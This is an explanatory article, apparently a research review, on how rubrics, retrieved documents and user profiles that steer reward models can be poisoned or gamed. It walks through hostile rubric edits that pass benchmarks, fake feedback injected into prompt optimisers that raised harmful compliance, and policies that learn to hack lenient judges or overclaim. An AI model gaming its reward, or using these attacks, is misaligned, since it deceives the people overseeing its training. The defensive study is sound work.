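# How the components that steer a reward model can be poisoned or gamed

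## How separate components steer a reward model

A reward model is a model, usually a language model, that scores the answers of another AI system, called the policy. Developers use these scores to train the policy, making high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models came into wide use with chatbots because there is no simple test for whether advice or an explanation is good.

Early reward models scored an answer using only the request and the answer itself. Many newer ones also take text from a separate module as input, such as a list of criteria for that request, documents from a search engine or a description of the user. This kind of module is a steering component. It can improve the scores, but it also lets people without access to the reward model change them.

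### From comparisons to a trained policy

People often cannot write down what makes an answer good, but they can say which of two answers they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the standard method, which relies on these preferences, into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, fit a reward model to human preferences, then let the policy write answers and adjust it according to the reward model's scores.

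For the second step developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference counts. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over many labelled pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. The procedure doesn't detect wrong labels, so if someone flips the label on a pair that the model had right, the larger correction goes in the wrong direction.

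The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy π writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the score only approximates quality, and a policy optimized without it learns to raise its score more than it improves its answers. One popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same request, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with positive results become more likely.

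Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The algebra is short. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the request alone, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one answer's score from the other's. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and its frozen copy:

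−log σ(β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

A developer can minimise this loss directly on labelled pairs. No separate model scores answers while the policy trains, but a person or system must label the pairs beforehand. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes systems in which a model applies written criteria to produce those labels. A corrupt component in such a system affects the policy through the labels instead of the scores.

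### From fixed scores to judges that read

The classic reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, which is why engineers call it a scalar reward model. Its standards are stored in its weights, so a developer who wants to change those standards has to collect new comparisons and train the model again.

A judge is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to score answers. It takes instructions in ordinary language, as a human grader would. When its verdicts are used to train a policy, researchers also call it a generative reward model or a verifier. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic judge as a function of the thing under evaluation and a supplied context, which may hold criteria, reference answers or worked examples. The survey is mostly about judges that also look for missing evidence, using search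 tools, code execution and stored notes. For instance, whether an answer gives the right dose of a drug may depend on current prescribing information that is neither in the answer nor in the judge's memory.

Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar ones on benchmarks built to test reward models, but large developers have switched to them anyway. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, states that the company dropped scalar reward models for tasks without an automatic check. It instead used training data with written criteria and a generative reward model, and the policy network itself judges the responses.

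### What the judge reads, and who writes it

Call the steered score

r(x, y | c, e, u)

where c stands for the criteria, e for retrieved text and u for the user's profile. Everything to the right of the bar can change from one request to the next while the judge's own weights stay the same. Few systems use all three inputs.

The criteria c are usually a rubric, a list of written requirements, often with weights. A person can write the rubric, but at training scale a model, called the criteria generator, usually does. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models write 7 to 20 items for each request, working from a reference answer. In *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each request with seven answers ordered from best to worst and wrote three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5, which stayed fixed for the whole training run. Other developers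 train their own generator, and *OpenRubrics* (2025) offers a large collection of requests with matching rubrics for that purpose. So the people who can write to c include the developer's staff, the company behind the generator, whoever assembled the generator's training data and whoever supplied the reference answers.

The retrieved text e comes from a retriever, a module that fetches documents or past examples for the judge. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used one to build a reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Before training, they ran a Google search for each training request, stored up to ten web pages, and dropped requests with fewer than three. During training, the retriever picked the eight passages closest to each new answer, and the judge gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction between the answer and the passages, and 0 otherwise. The paper's formal definition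 describes a store of "reliable documents", but in practice the store held what the search returned, so people outside the project wrote part of what the judge read.

Some retrievers fetch example preferences instead of documents. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) shows that such examples can raise a reward model's scores for harmful answers as well as lower them.

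Users supply the profile u, both deliberately and unintentionally. *P-GenRM* (2026) derives a persona and a set of criteria from their past interactions and stated preferences. Anyone who can write to the stored history can therefore change u.

### How weights become a ranking

Gunjal and colleagues give the usual formula for a weighted rubric. For each criterion j the judge decides whether the answer meets it (sⱼ = 1) or not (sⱼ = 0), and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

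r(x, y | c) = Σ wⱼ sⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Suppose a rubric gives accuracy a weight of 5, sources 3 and brevity 2. One answer is accurate and cites its sources but runs long, so it scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Another is accurate and brief but cites nothing, so it scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Swapping the last two weights lowers the first answer to 0.7 and raises the second to 0.8. The ranking reverses even though the judge's six decisions, three per answer, are unchanged and all correct.

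Even a gap of 0.1 can have a large effect on training. If GRPO compares only these two answers, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. After the swap, they are −1 and +1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the gap doesn't affect the adjusted scores, and the swap pushes the policy just as strongly in the opposite direction.

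The swap is also easy to miss. An obvious check on a rubric is whether it ranks a known good answer above a known bad one. A bad answer that is brief and well sourced but wrong scores 0.5 under either set of weights, below both accurate answers, so both rubrics pass. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same problem for generators in training, where a reward for ranking the preferred answer first does not ensure that the weights are right. It adds a second reward for putting the weights in the right order, which requires some independent knowledge of the correct order.

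Rubrics can also list faults, which have negative weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an answer that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of that fault's weight. The score is the total earned divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so it stays between 0 and 1.

This arithmetic applies only when software adds up the separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" and "optional" instead of numbers, and asking for one overall rating. This version did best in their experiments. With this method, a swapped label can influence the judge's rating, but nobody can calculate in advance by how much.

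### What developers get in return

The most obvious benefit is flexibility. A developer who wants answers to cite sources can add a line to the rubric instead of collecting new human comparisons. DeepSeek reports that its approach needs only a minimal set of human annotations. Retrieval lets a judge check facts that its training didn't cover. Chen and colleagues used a web-based reward to cut hallucinations, meaning false statements by the policy, by 39.3% in long answers.

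Gunjal and colleagues measured what rubrics add on 1,000 held-out medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. A policy trained on a plain judge's rating, with no rubric, scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised that to 31.7%. Generated rubrics gave 32.0% when the generator had no reference answer and 35.9% when it had one, about level with human-written rubrics at 34.8%. These figures probably overstate the benefit of rubrics, because HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the policy had trained under a similar kind of grading. Rubrics still helped on a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't have this overlap, but the best relative gain over the plain rating was 7%. Using one generic rubric for every request worked less well than using a separate rubric for each, so a developer cannot get the full benefit from a short fixed list that staff have checked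 by hand.

The second attraction of rubrics is legibility. A rubric shows which requirements an answer met, which a scalar score does not. Shan and Shao put interpretability first among the motives for rubrics, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, adds that explicit criteria make a reward easier to audit. But someone still has to read the criteria, and at 7 to 20 per request, the 20,000 medical requests in the training set of Gunjal and colleagues have between 140,000 and 400,000 of them. An intruder can also edit a rubric in a minute, just as a developer can.

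Personalisation is the least settled of the benefits. People want different things from an answer, and a single score for everyone has to average over their preferences. But in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding the user's raw profile to the judge's input made reward models worse at picking the answer that the user would prefer.

### Who can change a score, and when

Four kinds of actor can move r(x, y | c, e, u), and they differ mainly in what they can write to.

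Ordinary users write requests, the conversations behind their own profiles, and ratings, and they can shift a reward without meaning any harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. This is another example of the weight problem, here without an attacker and in a product with a very large audience. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unknown how much the clicks contributed.

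Outside authors write web pages and documents that a retriever may fetch. They have no access to the system and may not know it exists. Insiders, such as employees, and suppliers, such as the company whose model writes the criteria, have the most direct access. They can edit a rubric, a weight, a dataset or the generator.

The fourth actor is the policy in training. In most designs it writes only the answer y, but it gets many attempts. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers for each of 20,000 requests, or 320,000 scored attempts in a single pass. After each batch, the algorithm moved the policy towards whatever had scored well. The policy can therefore learn to exploit a weakness without any plan, as long as some answers hit the weakness by chance and score above the rest of their group.

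These actors can poison or game a reward model. Poisoning means corrupting the data, text or memory that a component learns from or reads. A supplier who swaps two weights is poisoning c, and an author who plants a false page for the retriever is poisoning e. Gaming means getting a high score without the quality that the score is meant to measure, and it can happen even when no component has been corrupted. When a policy learns to do this during training, it is usually called reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that a rubric does not remove the risk, because training still optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, and an answer can pass without being good. Poisoning and gaming can also occur together, as when a policy learns to repeat a planted falsehood because the judge now rewards it.

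The effect of corruption also depends on when it happens, because a steering component is first trained itself and then used during the policy's training. Corruption during the component's own training ends up in its weights. It may affect every request, or it may be a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, so an inspector who reads ordinary rubrics will find nothing wrong. Corruption while the component is in use sits in a piece of text, such as a rubric, a web page or a stored memory, which a person can in principle find and delete. Deleting it repairs the next score but does not undo what the policy has already learned from earlier ones.

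## Criteria that mislead the judge: poor rubrics and hostile edits

Changing a rubric changes what the judge measures. *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing rubrics, describes one judge with two different rubrics as "two different evaluators". A criteria generator that writes poor rubrics by mistake can therefore damage a reward just as a saboteur can, and most of the evidence concerns such mistakes.

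### How closely judges follow a rubric

Bad criteria do harm only if the judge applies them, and some judges barely do. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. For each one, a model reversed the meaning of one criterion while the answer stayed unchanged. A judge that applied the criterion would reverse its verdict every time. The judge tested, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. It did only slightly better (37.7%) when the criterion stayed fixed and the answer changed from one meant to satisfy it to one meant to violate it, so it responded poorly to changes in either. Part of the failure may also come from the small model that wrote the reversed criteria, although the researchers checked its work by hand.

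A judge can react to a rubric's layout even when it misses what a criterion means. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and paraphrased rubrics without changing their meaning, and GPT-4o-mini's scores shifted, most of all in methods that rely directly on the rubric's raw text. Converting the rubric into a locked specification and adjusting the scores afterwards reduced the shifts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem in which a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on which others it assesses at the same time. Someone who adds a criterion to a rubric may therefore change the verdicts on the existing ones.

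### The same judge with good and poor criteria

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how much rubric quality matters. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges, one based on Qwen3 and one on Tulu 3, and tested them on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer in each pair is the more polished one. The judge picks the better answer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

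Kawabata and Sugawara first gave each judge one rubric per item, written by the model the judge was built on. Most of these rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the right answer. The judges may have ignored the rubrics, or the rubrics may have been too bland to matter. To find out which, Kawabata and Sugawara generated five rubrics per item, had GPT-5 grade each from 1 to 5, and kept 300 items that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one poor one (1 or 2).

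| Rubric given to the judge | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Tulu3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Good | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Poor | 49.3% | 39.6% |

The rubric affects how well the judges perform. With a poor one, the Qwen3 judge did no better than chance, and the Tulu 3 judge did worse than chance.

The experiment is somewhat circular, though, because GPT-5 graded rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. A rubric that earns a high grade for pointing to the right answer will naturally help a judge find it. The experiment shows that rubrics can move these judges a long way in both directions, but not that anyone could tell good rubrics from poor ones before knowing which answer was right.

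*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because its human annotators wrote each rubric from the request, without seeing the answers. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen to be hard to judge, for instance because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. GPT-5.1 picked the better answer in 51.5% of pairs with no rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.9% with the human one. Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubrics than with the judges' own.

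One request in the set asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required an answer to admit this. The generated rubric instead required particular libraries and code structure, so the judge rejected an answer that was honest about its limits and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover everything. A policy trained with such verdicts as its reward would learn to overclaim.

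Newer models still have this problem. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% on the same benchmark using its own rubrics. But rubrics learned with the paper's method came within 0.3 points of the human ones, and the remaining gap was mostly in rare, high-stakes distinctions such as when to refuse. So the weakness comes from developers' usual practice of asking a model to write the rubric.

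A rubric written by a model can be worse than no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the request alone. When it also saw sample answers while writing the rubrics, accuracy rose to 66.8%. The paper's full method, which reached 73.3%, splits criteria that too many answers satisfy, discards those that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger one's, and reduces the weight of criteria that overlap. It is unclear why request-only rubrics lowered accuracy so much here but helped slightly on RubricBench. RubricBench's human annotators wrote good rubrics without seeing any answers, so the request does contain enough information,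 but models are bad at extracting it.

### A judge that can turn its rubric down

Shen and colleagues improve the rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara also change the judge, so that it can reject a rubric it classifies as misleading. Their system, C2, needs only ordinary preference labels.

For each training pair, a base model writes 16 rubrics. The researchers then measure how each rubric r changes the same model's margin when it acts as the judge:

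m(r) = log p(right answer | r) − log p(wrong answer | r)

A positive margin means the judge leans towards the right answer. A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is positive and larger than the margin without any rubric, and as misleading if its margin is negative and lower than the margin without one. For each pair, C2 keeps the strongest example of each kind. It uses these examples to train the criteria generator with DPO to write helpful rubrics. The judge is trained with GRPO. It must label each rubric helpful or misleading before it picks an answer, and it receives separate rewards for the label and the answer. In use, the judge discards any rubric it labels misleading and decides again without it.

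On RM-Bench as a whole, the Qwen3 judge scored 87.8% with C2, compared with 81.3% for a judge trained on the same preference data without rubrics. The average gain over four benchmarks was smaller, from 74.7% to 78.5%, which matches what the ordinary judge achieved with rubrics from a model four times its size. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens, but when the ordinary judge used as many on repeated votes, it still scored about two points lower on the one benchmark where this was tested. Policies also improved when C2 supplied the preference labels. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a policy's answers with a reference model's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 25.0% for Tulu 3 and from 38.2% to 40.9% for Qwen3.

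The test most relevant to poisoning varied the share of poor rubrics among the 300 items from 10% to 90%. As that share rose, the ordinary Qwen3 judge's score fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu 3, the ordinary judge fell from 53% to 39% and C2 from 51% to 46%. The ordinary Tulu 3 judge did slightly better than C2 when only 10% of the rubrics were poor, probably because a weak judge also rejects useful rubrics. Removing misleading examples from training lowered the Qwen3 system's average over three benchmarks from 83.5% to 80.7%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused.

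This is a good defence against accidents. Whether it works against sabotage is unknown, because every misleading rubric in the study came from a model meant to write helpful ones. C2 learns which rubrics to trust from preference labels, so it will tend to reject a rubric that contradicts those labels, even though developers often write rubrics to change what the judge prefers.

### Edits that pass the benchmark

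Unlike a careless editor, a hostile one can take advantage of knowing how the developer will check the edited rubric. Developers usually validate a rubric on a benchmark of human-labeled answer pairs, then use it on other requests without labels. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies edits that exploit this gap.

They call the effect rubric-induced preference drift. Let Agr(R, D) be the share of pairs in dataset D on which a fixed judge with rubric R agrees with the human label. An edit from R to R′ causes drift if both of these hold:

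Benchmark: Agr(R′, D_bench) ≥ Agr(R, D_bench) − ε

Target: Agr(R′, D_target) < Agr(R, D_target) − τ

Here ε is the small loss the developer would tolerate on the benchmark, and τ is the smallest loss on the target domain that counts as drift. The judge's weights, the requests and the answers stay the same.

The attacker in the study edits rubrics as part of normal work and has some labelled examples from both domains, so this is an attack by an insider or a supplier. The helpfulness experiments used UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, as the benchmark, and categories of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, as the targets. The harmlessness experiments paired up three safety datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB and Anthropic's hh-rlhf. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rubrics, Qwen3-14B was the judge, and each test set held 1,000 pairs that the attacker had not seen.

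| Benchmark and target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 |
| UltraFeedback, Arena real-world | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 |
| hh-rlhf, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 |
| UltraFeedback, Arena creative writing | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 |
| UltraFeedback, Arena problem solving | 0.728 → 0.730 | 0.615 → 0.576 |
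| PKU-SafeRLHF, hh-rlhf | 0.695 → 0.703 | 0.673 → 0.641 |
| RMB, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.817 → 0.856 | 0.690 → 0.674 |

The top row shows the paper's main result. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have seen a two-point improvement and adopted the rubric, even though the judge had gone from fairly reliable to little better than chance on the target.

It is also an outlier, since the median drop across the seven settings is 4.6 points. Reversing the roles of the same two datasets (bottom row) gave a drop of 1.6 points, which could be chance in a sample of 1,000. The attack worked in most settings, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the pair of datasets, and the paper gives no way to predict which pairs are vulnerable.

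The edited rubrics also worked on judges they were not written for. In the PKU-SafeRLHF and RMB setting, target accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.605 for Gemma-3-27B and from 0.731 to 0.543 for DeepSeek-V3, while benchmark accuracy rose for both. Across the four main settings, target accuracy fell in all eight results for these two judges, by 2 to 22 points. Replacing the judge but keeping the edited rubric therefore doesn't remove the problem. In some of these transfers, benchmark accuracy also fell, by up to 1.5 points, which a strict check would have flagged.

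Reading the rubrics might not help much either. Ding and colleagues asked a language model to compare each edited rubric with the human-written original, and it preferred the edited one in all 30 runs in each of the four main settings. They conclude that the drift comes from a change in priorities, since the rubrics are well made. But the same model preferred almost every machine-written rubric in the study, including most of those from the comparison methods. It may favor longer, more detailed text, which would make its preference weak evidence of quality. A developer who relies on a model to review rubric changes faces the same problem.

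The edited rubrics in the paper's examples look ordinary. One for helpfulness favours short, direct answers, and one for harmlessness treats refusing as safer than engaging. Reasonable people hold both views. "Accuracy" here means agreement with a dataset's human labels, so if Arena voters reward detail more than they should, a rubric that favours brevity will look like drift even though it corrects their bias. That could explain some of the smaller drops on helpfulness, but it is a poor explanation for a 28-point fall on a safety dataset.

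*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, already treats rubric manipulation as a class of attack, and it cites this paper for it.

### What the policy learns from the labels

A drifted judge does lasting damage if its verdicts are used to train another model. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 answer pairs per domain, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one, and trained policies on each set of labels with DPO. They tested two settings from the table, UltraFeedback with Arena real-world requests and hh-rlhf with PKU-SafeRLHF. For harmlessness, they started from "uncensored" models so that existing safety training would not mask the effect. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests per domain. A win rate below 50% means the policy trained with the edited rubric did worse.

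Policies with 8 billion parameters, trained and tested on the target domain, had win rates of 40.2% for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. Two separate reward models gave similar results, which matters because DeepSeek-V3 had also written the edited rubrics. In the paper's examples, the helpfulness policy answers a yes-or-no question with only "Yes", and the harmlessness policy refuses to discuss what people find physically attractive. These policies learned exactly what the labels rewarded, unlike a policy that games an unaltered rubric.

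On the benchmark domain, the edited harmlessness rubric had matched human labels slightly more often than the original. Yet a policy trained only on benchmark pairs won just 33.7% of comparisons on benchmark requests, and training on both domains lowered the win rate to 23.9%.

Part of the explanation is that two rubrics can each agree with 70% of the human labels and still disagree with each other on up to 60% of the pairs, if their errors fall on different pairs. DPO learns from the judge's labels, so two equally accurate rubrics can give it different training data. Ding and colleagues add that a benchmark tests the judge on a fixed set of answers, whereas a trained policy writes new ones. So a developer can't rely on the benchmark score alone, even when using the judge only on the kind of data it was validated on.

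These policies trained on labels that the judge had produced in advance. The study doesn't test a judge that uses an edited rubric to score a policy's answers during training, as in GRPO.

### Whether ordinary refinement drifts as well

Ding and colleagues also compared their attack with three other ways of rewriting a rubric and report that all of them lowered target accuracy to varying degrees. If honest refinement had this effect, it would be a problem for every team that revises its rubrics.

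The comparison doesn't support this. Two of the three methods used examples chosen to push the judge away from the human labels on the target domain, so both were attacks, though with different tools. Only the third, random search, resembles ordinary rewriting, because it wrote new rubrics from general guidelines without any feedback. But the researchers still picked its final rubric by the attacker's criterion.

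Despite that selection, the drops were mostly small. Across twelve combinations of judge and dataset, random search lowered target accuracy in nine, by 1 to 5 points, and raised it in three. On average, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. It fell in all four combinations that used Qwen3-14B, the judge used to select the rubrics. For the other two judges, the average loss was only half a point, which suggests that much of the effect came from the selection.

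Better evidence comes from studies in which nobody was trying to cause harm. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, then had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the rubric clauses on which five judges from three companies disagreed most. They used three datasets with human ratings: news summaries, medical conversations and chat. On the summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose after the edits by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the medical conversations, agreement with physicians fell by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the drop was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

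In Han and Kim's study, honest clarification of rubrics caused no clear drift and brought no clear benefit with human raters. It did make agreement between judges, a common sign of quality, look better without good reason. Han and Kim tuned and tested each rubric on the same kind of data, so their study can't rule out drift in a different domain.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, studied honest edits to rubrics. They found that adding context and representative examples tended to bring judges closer to human raters, while more complex criteria tended to move them further away. The same edit could also have opposite effects on different judges. On one set of student essays, an edited rubric for word choice raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama 3.1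 70B's from 0.55 to 0.51.

Ordinary refinement shifts a judge modestly and in directions that are hard to predict, which is a reason to recheck a rubric after each edit and with each new judge. The large drops in one direction that Ding and colleagues found occurred when someone was trying to cause them.

### When software tunes the criteria

Often a prompt optimiser edits the rubric instead of a person. In this kind of program, a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt using scores or comments on the results. An optimiser can rewrite a rubric because the rubric is part of the judge's prompt. Anyone who controls the scores or examples that the optimiser reads can therefore influence the rubric without permission to edit it.

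In Ding and colleagues' comparison, one of the two methods that received hostile examples was TextGrad, a widely known prompt optimiser. The rubrics it produced lowered Qwen3-14B's target accuracy by between 2 and 9 points in the four main settings, while benchmark accuracy stayed within a point of the original or rose. The researchers also used the attacker's criterion to choose among TextGrad's rubrics, so the hostile examples may not account for the whole drop.

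Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned feedback in more detail in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, but for a chatbot's general instructions rather than a judge's rubric. They ran TextGrad for 50 steps to make the chatbot more helpful, using GPT-4.1 as both the optimiser and the chatbot. After each step they measured how often the chatbot complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and they reported the highest rate.

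The study considers three attackers with different kinds of access. When an attacker could only submit harmful requests, the compliance rate in the default setup fell by 2 points from 7%, because the optimiser responded by making the instructions safer. An attacker who controlled the scores, for example by compromising an outside scoring service, raised compliance from 7% to 54%, or from 1% to 24% with GPT-5.1. The third attacker had no access to the scores but wrote fake feedback inside ordinary requests, and the optimiser mistook it for real feedback. This form of prompt injection raised compliance by 23 points, or by 10 points when only a tenth of the requests came from the harmful set.

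Even without false scores, harmful requests raised compliance when Zhao and colleagues replaced the default helpfulness score with another standard score that gave less weight to safety. They tried two such scores, and compliance rose by 16 points with one and 18 with the other. A developer's choice of metric can therefore do about as much damage as the injected feedback.

Their simple defence is for the developer to mark where each user's request begins and ends, so that the optimiser can tell it from real feedback. This cut the rise from 23 points to 7 without reducing the helpfulness score. The researchers ran each experiment only once and counted the worst result from many steps, so the remaining 7 points might be a real weakness or noise.

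Marking the boundaries does nothing against an attacker who controls the scores, and this was the more damaging attack in the default setup. Zhao and colleagues suggest defending against it by comparing several independent metrics and investigating when they diverge, but they did not test this defense.

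## Criteria that a policy can satisfy without answering well

Bad answers can pass a rubric even when nobody has tampered with it. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important, such as whether the answer is true, so that a bad answer passes even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. A better judge will wrongly credit fewer answers but can't make up for a missing criterion.

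Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two faults separately, using three strong judges that took no part in the training. To find wrong credit, they gave these judges the training judge's rubrics and looked for disagreements. To find missing criteria, they had the judges compare answers using the rubric and then without it.

### Credit for criteria that were not met

In the main experiments, the researchers used GRPO to train a policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical requests and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science requests. Each request had its own weighted rubric. They ran the training twice for each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model of the kind developers often choose because training needs so many verdicts. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run.

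The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different companies. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were crediting criteria that the answer didn't meet, which is the kind of error a policy can learn to exploit. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

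To follow this during training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps they tested the policy on 300 held-out requests per subject and picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

Exploitation rate(t) = Σ w · N(t) · J(t) / Σ w · N(t)

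The sums run over every criterion of every test request, and w is the criterion's weight. N(t) is 1 if the criterion is newly credited at test t and 0 otherwise. J(t) is 1 if all three panel judges find that the answer doesn't meet the criterion and 0 otherwise. If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because one lenient judge is enough to make J(t) 0.

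Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. According to the panel, most of the new credit by the end was for things the answers did not do. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak medical judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

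A share like this can rise because there are more wrong credits or fewer correct ones, and both seem to have happened. The panel's score for the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 25% to about 38% by the middle of training, then slipped to 36%, while the weak judge's score for it kept rising. On HealthBench, which has physician-written rubrics, the same policy also rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%.

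The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked all the judges against medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 criteria per subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The panel's members scored 79 to 81 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so there is no strong reason to side with the panel when the two disagree, and some of the 15–28% may be the panel's own error. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so the results for the weak judge are more reliable. Each condition had only one training run.

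In the four runs, the judge wrongly gave credit 53,447 times. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on what the judge had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion, such as giving only the dose when the criterion required a dose and a side effect. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when it was not. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the specific claim required.

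The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly identical for both and barely changed during training. The errors therefore seem to come more from the difficulty of checking written criteria than from flaws specific to one model. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might reduce the first type, though the study did not test this.

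### When a policy finds a judge's bias

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting known biases. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the score of an ordinary judge:

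biased score = clean score + α · b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the size of the bonus. The policy trains on the biased score, but the software records both parts of it, so the researchers can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus by giving worse answers.

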